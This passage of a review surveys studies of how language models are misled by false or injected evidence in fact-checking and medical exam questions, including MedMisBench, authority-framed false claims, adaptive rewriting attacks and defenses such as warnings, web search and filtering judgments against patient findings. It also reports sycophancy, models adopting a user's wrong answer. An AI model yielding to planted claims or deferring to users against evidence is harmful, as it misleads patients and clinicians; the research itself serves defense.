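*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) avoids this with a fourth label, "conflicting", and a rule for using it. The label applies when some passages establish the claim, others directly contradict it, and nothing else in the text, such as a later date or a correction, resolves the disagreement. Under such a rule, a model is clearly wrong if it picks a side without a reason or if it reports a conflict between this year's figure and last year's.

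The order effects in the thesis are easier to judge. Swapping the order of two documents leaves the evidence unchanged, so it should not change the verdict, whether the task is to decide if the claim is true or to decide what the documents support. Amirshahi found that the models were sensitive to order, as GPT-4.1 may have been in her test on health questions.

Other work suggests the same. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew longer and depended substantially on where the relevant evidence appeared. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models tended to settle on an answer from the first documents and that their later reasoning failed to override it. One partial remedy in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* is to send the same prompt five times, with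 the passages in a different order each time, and take a vote. This should average out the effect of position, but not the effect of a false passage, which is in the prompt all five times.

### Removing the evidence

A fact-checking model can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring its evidence. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this failure in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked a model for a verdict on a claim and the sentences it relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. They repeated this for four rounds.

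They used only claims for which the original evidence supported or refuted the claim. Once that evidence has gone, the model should answer "not enough information". Accuracy here still means agreement with the original label, so ideally it falls to zero. They report how much of the initial accuracy disappears, from which one can work out these percentages for FEVER, a large set of claims about facts in Wikipedia, and for Check-COVID:

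| | FEVER: start | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | Check-COVID: start | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 88.6 | 29.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 79.9 | 23.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 83.7 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 83.1 | 45.9 | 6.0 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on stored knowledge than on the evidence, but the table doesn't really support that. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B loses most of its accuracy after the first round, and on Check-COVID very little accuracy is left after the fourth.

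The accuracy that remains after one round may also come from evidence the models did not cite at first. On Check-COVID, Llama's first citations covered only 64% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, and GPT-4o-mini's covered 75%. Deng and colleagues note that annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim, not every sentence that would settle it.

Stored knowledge better explains why Llama and GPT-4o-mini still got some FEVER claims "right" after four rounds. Many FEVER claims are well-known facts, such as that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. Llama-3-8B kept its verdict on that claim after the relevant sentence was gone, and cited an unrelated one instead.

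In the instructions shown in their paper, Deng and colleagues ask the model to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence", so keeping the verdict is an error. It would not be an error if someone just wanted to know where Queen came from. Their measure also doesn't distinguish abstaining from switching from "supported" to "refuted". Both lower the agreement with the original label, but switching would be a worse mistake than keeping the verdict.

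Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem much worse. After training on FEVER claims with their evidence, Llama-3.1-8B had an initial accuracy of 96.2% on FEVER and still scored 85.6% after four rounds. Its training data included no examples with missing evidence, so it was not trained to abstain. Deng and colleagues therefore trained a version on pairs of examples. One example in each pair had the evidence and the usual label, and the other had no evidence and the label "not enough information". After a single round, this version's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 0.9% on FEVER and from 88.9% to 6.5% on Check-COVID, which was not in its training data.

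Deng and colleagues write that this didn't reduce fact-checking performance, which is true compared with the original Llama. But compared with a model trained the same way without the examples that lacked evidence, accuracy with the full evidence dropped from 91.1% to 88.9% on Check-COVID and from 84.8% to 74.9% on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change. Some of the lost correct answers may have come from stored knowledge.

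The training could also make a model easier to mislead, although Deng and colleagues tested missing evidence rather than false evidence. A model that has learned to give no verdict without support from the passage may rely less on stored knowledge that could contradict a false passage. In the formula above, $f_T$ would increase, but $f_F$ probably would too.

On Check-COVID, Amirshahi counts it as a weakness when a model changes its verdict after the evidence is reversed, while Deng and colleagues count it as a weakness when a model keeps its verdict after the evidence is removed. The two findings are compatible, because a model may follow the passage when it contains evidence about the claim and rely on stored knowledge when it doesn't.

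### Counting one trial twice

Evidence can also mislead when every passage is true, if several come from the same source. A clinical trial often produces more than one article, such as a main report and a later subgroup analysis. Both may support a claim, but the second isn't independent confirmation, because it describes the same patients. For this reason, Cochrane's handbook tells reviewers to link the reports of a study.

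Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models make this distinction. In one case, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The model first gets the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial called ARISE.

Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly which of two reports added independent evidence, and it chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three cases. In separate prompts, they asked it to weigh all the evidence for the claim and mark whether the new report was independent corroboration. But in these prompts, it marked the second report of the same trial as independent in all 15 attempts. It did recognize exact copies as duplicates, so it wasn't just counting documents.

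The difference may come more from the prompts than from the model. The prompt for the direct question explains that a follow-up or subgroup analysis of the same study is not independent. The printed prompt for weighing the evidence does not explain this, and "independent corroboration" could loosely mean a separate publication. The answer is wrong by the standards of medical reviewing, but less clearly wrong under the instructions given.

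The later tests fit this reading, at least for GPT-5.5. In one of the three cases, Krishna and colleagues added the rule that reports of the same trial can add detail but not independent support, and the model made the mistake in none of five attempts. In two further cases, telling the model to group the reports by trial reduced the mistake from four attempts in five to none, and the model still credited the trial that was independent. Qwen3-4B kept making the mistake with both the rule and the grouping instruction, so a clear prompt isn't enough for every model. These results come from only a handful of cases, since repeating a prompt five times shows only how stable the answer is.

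Counting a trial twice rarely matters if the trial is sound, because the claim is supported either way. If the trial is fraudulent or someone has altered its results, each further report makes the false result look better established. Rewording seems to strengthen this effect. According to Krishna and colleagues' summary, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that paraphrases of one document could be more persuasive than separate documents. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tells models not to let "repeated or copied passages" outweigh conflicting evidence. A subgroup analysis with its own title, authors and figures is neither a repeat nor a copy, so a model could follow that rule and still count the trial twice.

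## Multiple-choice questions with false claims aimed at one option

Zhao and Yang suggested that MedQA's answer options may protect a model from misinformation, but their loosely matched false claims probably rarely supported any of those options. A claim that supports one of the wrong options is a harder test because the model can choose the answer it suggests.

### How MedMisBench pairs questions with false claims

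The largest test of this kind is MedMisBench, from June 2026. Zhou and colleagues started with 25,726 questions from five datasets and kept 10,932:

| Dataset | Questions | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exams | 3,112 | 24.5% |
| MedMCQA | Medical exams | 3,986 | 95.3% |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level exams | 1,544 | 63.0% |
| MedJourney | Stages of a patient's care, in Chinese | 2,197 | 56.8% |
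| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Very hard academic questions, of which only medical ones remain | 93 | 3.7% |

A language model filtered the questions, keeping only those where a single type of false claim could apply naturally to every wrong option while the correct answer stayed correct. It was told to reject a question when in doubt. This is probably why three quarters of the MedQA questions were removed.

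Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one sentence for each option, a true one for the correct answer and a false one for each of the others. The false sentences are of five types:

- a reversed relationship or order of events, such as a sepsis protocol that requires an antibiotic before the scan that should come first
- a false threshold, such as a blood pressure above which a heart drug is supposedly always right
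- a misread symptom, such as a rash that supposedly establishes a particular blood disorder
- an irrelevant detail presented as important, such as a recent eyelid blister that supposedly explains an eye infection
- an invented exception, such as a vaccination that supposedly exempts a family from antibiotics

The false sentence in each question was also randomly assigned to be a plain statement with no source, a belief attributed to the patient or a relative, or a quotation from an authority such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol.

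The clinical panel that rated the harm of 89 responses also checked the corresponding questions. None of these came from MedJourney, because not everyone on the panel read Chinese. The panel found that the original answer was still the best one in 75 cases (84%), but that the added sentence was clearly false in only 65 (73%).

### Half of the correct answers lost

In the main test, the prompt contained the false sentence for one wrong option, chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 11 configurations. The table shows the higher level where there were two (all figures are percentages):

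| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after injection | ASR | TASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 44.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 22.2 | 65.1 | 46.0 |
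| Average of all 11 configurations | 71.1 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 45.4 |

Giving a model a fixed list of options doesn't protect it from a false claim aimed at one of them. Of the correct answers that became wrong, an average of 88% moved to the option the claim supported. If the switches were random, the share would be about a third on questions with four options and lower on questions with more.

High accuracy didn't protect the models either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest clean accuracy and still lost nearly two thirds of its correct answers. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data, lost as many as the general-purpose Qwen model.

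Some of the changed answers may have been defensible, since the panel doubted the answer marked correct in 16% of the questions it checked. But even if models had changed their answers on every such question, excluding those questions would lower the average ASR only from 51.5% to about 42%.

The test also had no control that added a harmless sentence instead. However, GPT-5.4 lost only 6.0% of its correct answers when the false sentence came from the patient. Extra text and random variation would affect those questions too, so they can explain only a small part of its overall ASR of 36.1%.

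Of the 89 responses, 38.2% were worst-case, and the share rose to 44.6% where the claim was clearly false, so ambiguous claims don't explain the panel's harm ratings. Only five responses gave the correct answer and rejected the claim, though the sample probably overrepresented failures.

The commercial models in this test came out in February and March 2026, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) ran some of the same questions on Qwen3.8-27B. Its TASR on the MedXpertQA items was 36.7%, compared with 49.4% for Qwen3.6-27B in the original test, but the prompts differed. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a single sentence could make the newer GPT-5.6 models give up correct answers on PubMedQA, though those sentences were meant to be true.

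### Why targeting is only part of the explanation

On the MedQA items in MedMisBench, the average ASR was 46.4% and accuracy fell by 32.9 points, from 79.5% to 46.6%. In Zhao and Yang's experiment, MedQA accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points. The drop was probably larger in MedMisBench because each of its false claims supported a listed answer.

Other differences between the two studies could account for some of the gap. They tested different models, and Zhao and Yang told theirs in the prompts that the claims were unsupported. Zhou and colleagues also filtered MedQA down to the quarter of questions that best suited a false claim. The comparison suggests that targeting matters but doesn't prove it.

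A better test comes from an October 2025 study that used the same questions and models for both kinds of text. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, let five models answer 1,273 MedQA questions and then challenged each answer in a second message. Some of these messages contained a passage that supported a wrong option on the list, and others contained a passage that supported a diagnosis not on the list. GPT-4.1 wrote both kinds. The passages for listed options had to be medically accurate, so they were misleading rather than false. These are the percentages of correct answers:

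| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 27B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 84.7 | 64.2 |
| Request to double-check | 81.5 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 84.1 | 64.4 |
| "A senior clinician" prefers a wrong option | 54.0 | 92.0 | 88.8 | 75.3 | 32.9 |
| Passage for a diagnosis not on the list | 73.4 | 77.8 | 64.6 | 79.3 | 54.0 |
| Passage for a wrong option on the list | 29.9 | 49.0 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 20.7 |
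| Same passage, as information the user found | 13.5 | 47.8 | 32.5 | 27.6 | 24.4 |

The passage supporting an unlisted diagnosis lowered accuracy by 15 points on average, and the passage supporting a listed option lowered it by 50. A list of answers therefore seems to protect a model only from wrong answers that aren't on the list.

The list may not explain the whole 35-point gap. Manczak and colleagues aimed the passages for listed options at the second most likely answer, so these passages may have been more convincing than those for unlisted diagnoses. The message with the unlisted diagnosis also referred the model back to the four original options.

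Manczak and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the later turn and describe the models as fairly robust to misleading text in the first prompt. But they never put these passages in the first prompt. They mostly tested short suggestions there, such as a patient's self-diagnosis or a colleague's opinion.

The timing of a suggested wrong option mattered much more for Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 89.3% when the suggestion was in the first prompt and 48.6% when it was in the second message, while GPT-4.1 fell only from 92.1% to 89.5%. Timing therefore can't explain why a passage lowered GPT-4.1's score by more than 40 points. Scores in MedMisBench also fell when the false claims were in a single prompt with the question.

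Some of Claude's drop in accuracy came simply from reconsidering its answer. When the second message asked it to identify and remove any assumptions, without suggesting an answer, its accuracy fell to 69.6%. Manczak and colleagues write that such neutral requests had little or no effect, but this is true only of the other four models.

Longer passages lowered accuracy more for GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, but not for Claude. Accuracy also fell more on questions about patient care than on questions about basic science. Further challenges in the conversation usually lowered accuracy less than their separate effects would predict, and some models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost.

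### Who makes the claim

In MedMisBench, the average ASR varied greatly with the source of the false claim, from 18.5% for patients to 65.2% for no source and 69.5% for an authority. Each question had only one source, so the patient group could have had easier questions by chance. To check this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the sources on 600 questions and retested three models. Patient claims were still by far the least effective.

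Aiming a false claim at one option is therefore not enough to mislead a strong model reliably. Patients' claims supported a listed option, as the others did, but GPT-5.4 lost only 6.0% of its correct answers when the claim came from a patient, compared with 55.1% when it had no source. This result also weakens the comparison with Zhao and Yang, because a claim that the prompt calls unsupported may be about as easy to dismiss as a patient's theory.

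Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same pattern when they reran 8,627 of the questions with a different prompt. They also tried bare assertions that a particular option was correct, which misled models more than fabricated evidence did. With GPT-5.4, these assertions raised the share of answers that matched the wrong option by 71 percentage points when they came from an authority, 53 with no source and 4 when they came from the patient.

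Average ASR was 64.1% for invented exceptions and 20.9% for irrelevant details, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found no comparable effect of the type of false content once they accounted for its source. The filter that chose a type for each question also received the source, so irrelevant details may have come from patients more often.

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) provides a cleaner test of authority, because only a few words change between its hints. It adds a comment from "another novice physician" or "another expert physician" to questions from MedQA, MedXpertQA and a third exam dataset. The physician either thinks the answer is "probably A" or is "confident" that it is A, where A is the most plausible wrong option. The comments generally lowered the accuracy of two small medical models, and the physician's expertise had a particularly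 strong influence.

Some claims of authority work better than others. Sakib and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 591 MedQA questions, targeting the same wrong option in every version of a question. The TASR was 6.1% when a self-described board-certified specialist called that option appropriate, and 36.9% when a note reported it as the consensus of a specialist team. It was 38.4% when a sentence called the option the logical conclusion without citing anyone. Perhaps the model gives less weight to claims from people who stress their own credentials.

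It is reasonable for a model to give more weight to a guideline than to a patient's theory, as a doctor would, and a model that ignored every hospital protocol in its prompt would be of little use in a hospital. But a model can't check whether a quoted protocol exists, and anyone can label a false claim a guideline.

Claims that cause more wrong answers don't always cause more dangerous ones. In a regression on the panel's ratings, the odds of a worst-case response were 0.37 times as high for claims from an authority as for claims with no source, even though authority claims had a slightly higher ASR. For claims from a patient, the odds were 0.05 times as high as for claims with no source. The ratings cover only 89 questions, so these estimates are rough.

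### One true sentence among several false ones

In the mixed condition, the prompt contains the true sentence and all the false ones. Average accuracy was almost unchanged at 70.5%, and ASR was 18.7%, compared with 51.5% for a single false claim.

This average combines opposite results. GPT-5.4's accuracy at medium reasoning effort rose from 81.3% with a clean prompt to 85.0% in the mixed condition, and it lost only 4.2% of its correct answers. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 36.7%, and it lost 52.0% of its correct answers. A strong model can evidently often tell which of several conflicting sentences is true, while a weaker one gives the true sentence no more weight than the others.

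The true sentence also revealed the answer to questions the models couldn't otherwise solve. On the HLE items, average accuracy rose from 21.3% to 35.1%. When Linzmayer and Elhadad tested true sentences on their own, all three of their models chose the correct option more than 88% of the time, even a small one that scored 47% without help. Part of the recovery in the mixed condition is therefore a clean gain, as defined earlier, rather than protection against the false claims.

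It's also unclear what provides the protection. Compared with the main test, the mixed condition adds a true sentence and false sentences for all the other wrong options. A model may recognize the true sentence, or the false ones may cancel each other out because each supports a different answer. Testing a prompt with all the false sentences and no true one would distinguish between these explanations.

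### More reasoning, warnings and web search

Letting a model reason for longer helped in some cases and hurt in others:

| | Less reasoning: clean accuracy | ASR | More reasoning: clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.9 | 39.6 | 81.3 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | 42.6 | 75.6 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1 | 61.7 | 83.5 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.0 | 37.5 | 77.6 | 54.0 |

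With more reasoning, the questions that count toward ASR include harder ones, on which the model may be more easily misled. This can't fully explain Flash-Lite's result, because its accuracy under attack on all questions also fell, from 47.4% to 37.2%. Longer reasoning may also give a model more opportunity to build an argument on the false sentence.

Oh and colleagues found that the best way to use extra computation depends on the model. Increasing the maximum response length sixteenfold helped m1-7B, which tends to reason at length, but did little for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which seldom uses the extra space. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B did better with a combination of repeated revision and a vote among several answers.

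With the right method, both models returned to about the accuracy they had without the misleading comment on MedQA, but a large gap remained on MedXpertQA. A model that can't work out the answer itself has little basis for rejecting a physician's confident false claim, however long it reasons.

Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added medical context might be false or misleading, and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted knowledge. On 600 questions, the warning lowered ASR from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B.

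These gains are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues report no-warning results for the same 600 questions in two places, apparently from separate runs, and the ASRs differ by up to 6 points. The warning may also lower clean accuracy, which for Gemini was 81.5% with the warning and 85.3% without it.

Web search produced the largest improvement, but on very few questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite could search the web, open pages and check whether a source supported their answer before giving it. Zhou and colleagues tried this only on the 93 HLE items, most of which the models got wrong even with a clean prompt. The percentages therefore correspond to small counts:

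| | Correct answers lost without search | Correct answers lost with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 27 (81.5%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 of 23 (78.3%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |

Both improvements are too large to be chance, but the difference between the two models with search is borderline. Search seems to have helped mainly by letting the models check the false claim, not by letting them look up the answers to these public questions, because it raised their clean accuracy by only about 4 points. In the mixed condition, though, Flash-Lite lost a third of its correct answers with search, about as many as without it.

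### Checking each judgment against the patient's findings

A model that has followed a false note will often reject it when asked about it separately. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a model had chosen the attacker's answer and asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the added text. The model answered no in 84% to 89% of these cases.

They built a defense on this in October 2026. In one of their examples, a system recommends the drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. After someone adds a note that cites expert consensus, it recommends reassurance instead. The defense then works as follows:

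1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model looks for judgments that support the system's answer or rule out an alternative. If there are none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, and disregards who is supposed to have made it.
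4. The defense deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

In the example, the defense deletes the consensus note but keeps a true statement that the newborn is at high risk, and the system recommends zidovudine again.

Sakib and colleagues tested single models and two systems in which several models discuss a case, MDAgents and MedAgents. Each of the 591 MedQA questions appeared with eight different attacks, six that tried to persuade the model and two that gave it instructions. PromptArmor, the strongest existing defense in the comparison, looks for injected text and removes it. The figures are TASRs across all eight attacks:

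| | No defense | PromptArmor | New defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B alone | 28.7 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 52.2 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9 | 23.9 | 7.4 |

Discussion gave little protection because every participant read the same false note. PromptArmor worked well against the instructions but poorly against persuasion, and it flagged none of the MedMisBench claims, which contain no instructions. On three sets of MedMisBench questions, the new defense lowered TASR for MDAgents with Qwen from 25.5–36.1% to 3.8–5.4%. On another benchmark, where the same system answered in its own words using documents that contained unsafe advice, the defense reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1%.

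The defense hardly changed clean accuracy on MedQA, but it also removes true notes. A true consensus note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defense. On the MedXpertQA items, a true sentence raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defense. The system kept less than half of the benefit in both cases. The checking model keeps only judgments it can confirm, so it tends to delete expert advice on the questions where the system needs help.

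Exam questions may also make the defense look better than it would on hospital records. They consist mostly of findings, so the injected note is often one of very few judgments in the text. A test on 100 MedQA questions tried a version of the defense that skipped the check and deleted every judgment whenever the second step raised a flag. It stopped slightly more attacks than the full defense, with almost the same accuracy on true notes. Real records are full of diagnoses and plans that a doctor needs, so deleting every judgment would remove useful information, and the defense would depend much more on the check.

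With the defense in place, an attacker who could see the system's answers and rewrite the note up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of 100 cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The defense also assumes the patient's findings are correct, so it can't detect a false laboratory value.

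## Closed and open answer formats compared

MedMisBench and the other exam-based tests gave models a list of answers to choose from, so they can't show whether the same false claims would lower accuracy more or less if models had to write their own answers. No published experiment on medical questions seems to report how much the same false claims lower accuracy in each format. Several studies make similar comparisons, but in most of them the questions or the scoring also differ between formats, and the medical study that matches these best didn't give models any false claims.

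### Yes/no and free-form questions with false context

The earliest evidence comes from *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024), which tested Gemma 2, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral on questions from BioASQ. All four are much weaker than current models. Biomedical experts wrote the questions and marked the snippets of research abstracts that answer them. The models answered 1,350 questions with yes or no and another 1,050 in up to five sentences.

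Each model answered with no context, with the correct snippets and with false versions of the snippets. The same four models also wrote the false versions. For a yes/no question, the writer received the opposite of the correct answer and changed the snippets to support it. For a free-form question, the writer first had to make up a wrong answer. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

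| | No context | Correct context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 81.0 | 95.2 | 21.3 |
| Free-form | 39.3 | 63.7 | 13.3 |

The false context cut accuracy on yes/no questions by 74% of its no-context level, and accuracy on free-form questions by 66%. The drops differ more in percentage points, at 60 and 26, partly because free-form accuracy started at 39% and so could not have fallen by 60 points.

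The correct context may be a better baseline, because it came with the same instructions as the false one. Relative to that baseline, the models lost 78% of their accuracy on yes/no questions and 79% on free-form ones. However, the closed format again looks much worse when the comparison uses odds. Compared with no context, the false context divided the odds of a correct answer by 16 on yes/no questions and by 4 on free-form ones.

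The proportional losses also depend on which model wrote the false context:

| Writer of the false context | Accuracy lost, yes/no | Accuracy lost, free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 58% | 44% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 | 94% | 91% |

The open format looks safer than the closed one when Gemma or Mixtral writes the misinformation, but more dangerous when GPT-4o-mini writes it. This may be because a writer's skill at inventing a plausible wrong answer matters only for open questions.

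Even a consistent difference would be hard to attribute to the format, because the two formats used different questions. The instructions also limited what a model could say in an open answer. Bondarenko and Viehweger told the models that they could assume the context was accurate and should use as much of it as possible without referring to it. A model that noticed a conflict with established research was therefore not supposed to mention it, although it had five sentences in which to answer.

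GPT-4o-mini graded the free-form answers by deciding whether each had the same meaning as the expert's answer. Overly strict grading could explain part of the low free-form accuracy, which was only 64% even with the correct snippets. The grades also don't show whether a model adopted the falsehood, because a wrong free-form answer may be the model's own mistake. In the yes/no format, the only wrong answer is the one the false context supports.

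The paper's accuracy figures are a safer basis for comparing the formats than its attack success rates, some of which can't be right. The attack success rates average 64% for yes/no questions and 62% for free-form ones, which would suggest that the format makes little difference. But when Llama wrote the false context, Gemma's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 81.0% to 4.1%, so Gemma must have lost about 95% or more of its originally correct answers. The paper gives an attack success rate of 83.1% for this case. That can't be a share of all questions either, since Gemma answered only 81.0% of them correctly to begin with.

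### The same medical questions with and without options

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) compared closed and open formats on the same questions, but did not add any false claims. They took four-option questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. GPT-4.1 rewrote the last sentence of each as an open question and left the patient's details unchanged. They then dropped questions that make sense only with their options, which left 3,154. They excluded PubMedQA because they considered its yes/no questions unsuitable for conversion.

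They tested 11 models, six of which appear below. In the last column, the phrase "None of the provided options" replaced the correct option, so choosing it was the right answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three sources:

| | Four options | Own words | "None of the provided options" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 85.8 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 84.6 | 55.2 |
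| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4 | 79.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.6 | 70.6 | 30.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.6 | 69.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6 | 67.5 | 15.0 |

When models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options, all five large models scored 2.5 to 4.8 points lower and all six small models scored 5 to 12 points higher. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options interfere with small models' reasoning, while large models benefit from the structure of a list.

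Some of the difference may come from the grading. A language model matched each free answer to one of the four options, and a second model judged the answers that matched none. The matching agreed with human annotators in 95.5% of 300 cases, so its error rate of 4.5% is about as large as the large models' entire loss. Most of the small models' gains are too large for an error of that size to explain. But a grader that is given the options might still match a vague answer to the correct one.

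The main lesson for misinformation research is that each format needs its own clean baseline. If a false claim had left Gemma-3-4B at 50% in both formats, the model's score would have dropped by about 6 points with the options and 17 without them. The results also suggest that a comparison of formats on small models may not hold for large ones.

Answer options can help a model choose correctly even without the question. When Cocchieri and colleagues showed three of the large models only the options, the models chose correctly 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one case, the options were a foot brace, two operations and "reassurance". GPT-5-mini inferred that the patient was probably a baby with an inward-turning foot and correctly chose reassurance.

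The models may have recalled some of these answers, since they were told that they had trained on the dataset and should try to recall it. Either way, a list of options gives a model clues that it would lack in an open format. These clues might help it resist a false claim, or they might only raise its clean accuracy. ReMedQA contains no false claims, so its results can't distinguish between the two.

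### Disagreeing with a user in both formats

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 items in both formats. The items included 70 opinion questions that put pressure on the model, for example by having a user express a strong view. They test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. The table shows three of the five item types, in percent:

| | Multiple choice | Open |
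|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions: answers that resist the user's view | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA: true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| MMLU: correct answers | 85.4 | 76.2 |

In the open format, the models resisted the user's opinion more often but answered fewer MMLU questions correctly. If the same were true of false medical claims, giving a model a list of answers would raise its clean accuracy but also make it easier to mislead.

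There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over. The opinion questions have no factually correct answer, and an open answer can discuss both sides instead of choosing one. The scoring methods also differed, with a program reading the multiple-choice answers and a language model judging the open ones. Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement, not to a change in the models. TruthfulQA is closer to medical misinformation, but the comparison used only 30 questions, so the gap equals fewer than two of them.

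*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model responds to objections to its factual answers. After the model answered, a user told it that it was probably wrong and, in some versions, named a different answer. The paper measured the *follow rate*, the share of final answers that matched the user's.

Llama-3.1-8B's follow rate rose by almost the same amount in both formats when the user named an answer. For the simplest objection, the only one in the multiple-choice test, the increase was 48.9 points on multiple-choice questions and 49.5 points on free-form ones. The free-form average across all four strengths of objection was 26.8 points, but it isn't comparable with the multiple-choice figure because in the two strongest objections the user already named an answer in both versions, which left little difference to measure.

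The corresponding figures for Qwen3-4B were 14.1 points on multiple choice and 15.1 on free-form questions, the latter again averaged over four strengths. If the strongest two contributed as little as they did for Llama, the effect of the simplest objection was around 30 points, about twice as large as with multiple choice, possibly because Qwen hardly ever changed a correct multiple-choice answer when the user named no alternative.

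These comparisons are still imperfect because the multiple-choice questions covered general knowledge and science, while the free-form ones covered mathematics and medical advice. The follow rate also includes cases in which the model was wrong and the user named the correct answer, so it measures the model's tendency to follow the user more than damage from misinformation.

A closed format usually comes with an instruction such as "answer with the letter only", which can also affect the result. On 36 multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction out of the user's objection and into the original question. Qwen2.5-3B then gave up correct answers 19 points more often, while Qwen3-4B did so 8 points less often. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, but the opposite results suggest that differences between formats could partly be due to the instructions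 that come with them.

### The missing comparison

*How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) used the same false claims in closed and open questions. The closed questions asked whether a claim was true or false, while the open questions presupposed it, as the paper's title does. Models that recognized a claim as false in the closed version did not necessarily handle the open version well.

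That is a useful warning about closed tests of knowledge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format. Asking "Is this true?" directs the model's attention to the claim in a way that a question assuming the claim does not. A fair comparison would present the claim the same way in both formats.

Mo and colleagues tested their altered clinical trials in both closed and open answer formats, but they also changed the questions, so their results don't show how much a false claim hurts performance.

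Outside medicine, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) has materials suitable for comparing the two formats. It pairs passages about celebrities, buildings, artworks and company logos, each with one false fact, with open questions and four-option questions. The facts are simple, such as who designed a building and when, so even a clear difference between the formats might not apply to a diagnosis.

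Medical researchers could build the experiment largely from existing datasets. MedMisBench has a false sentence for every wrong option, and ReMedQA has open versions of questions from two of the same sources, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 1,259 from MedQA. MedMisBench kept about 95% of the MedMCQA questions that ReMedQA drew from and about a quarter of MedQA. If the two selections were unrelated, they would share about 1,250 questions. By the earlier estimate, about 360 would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between two drops.

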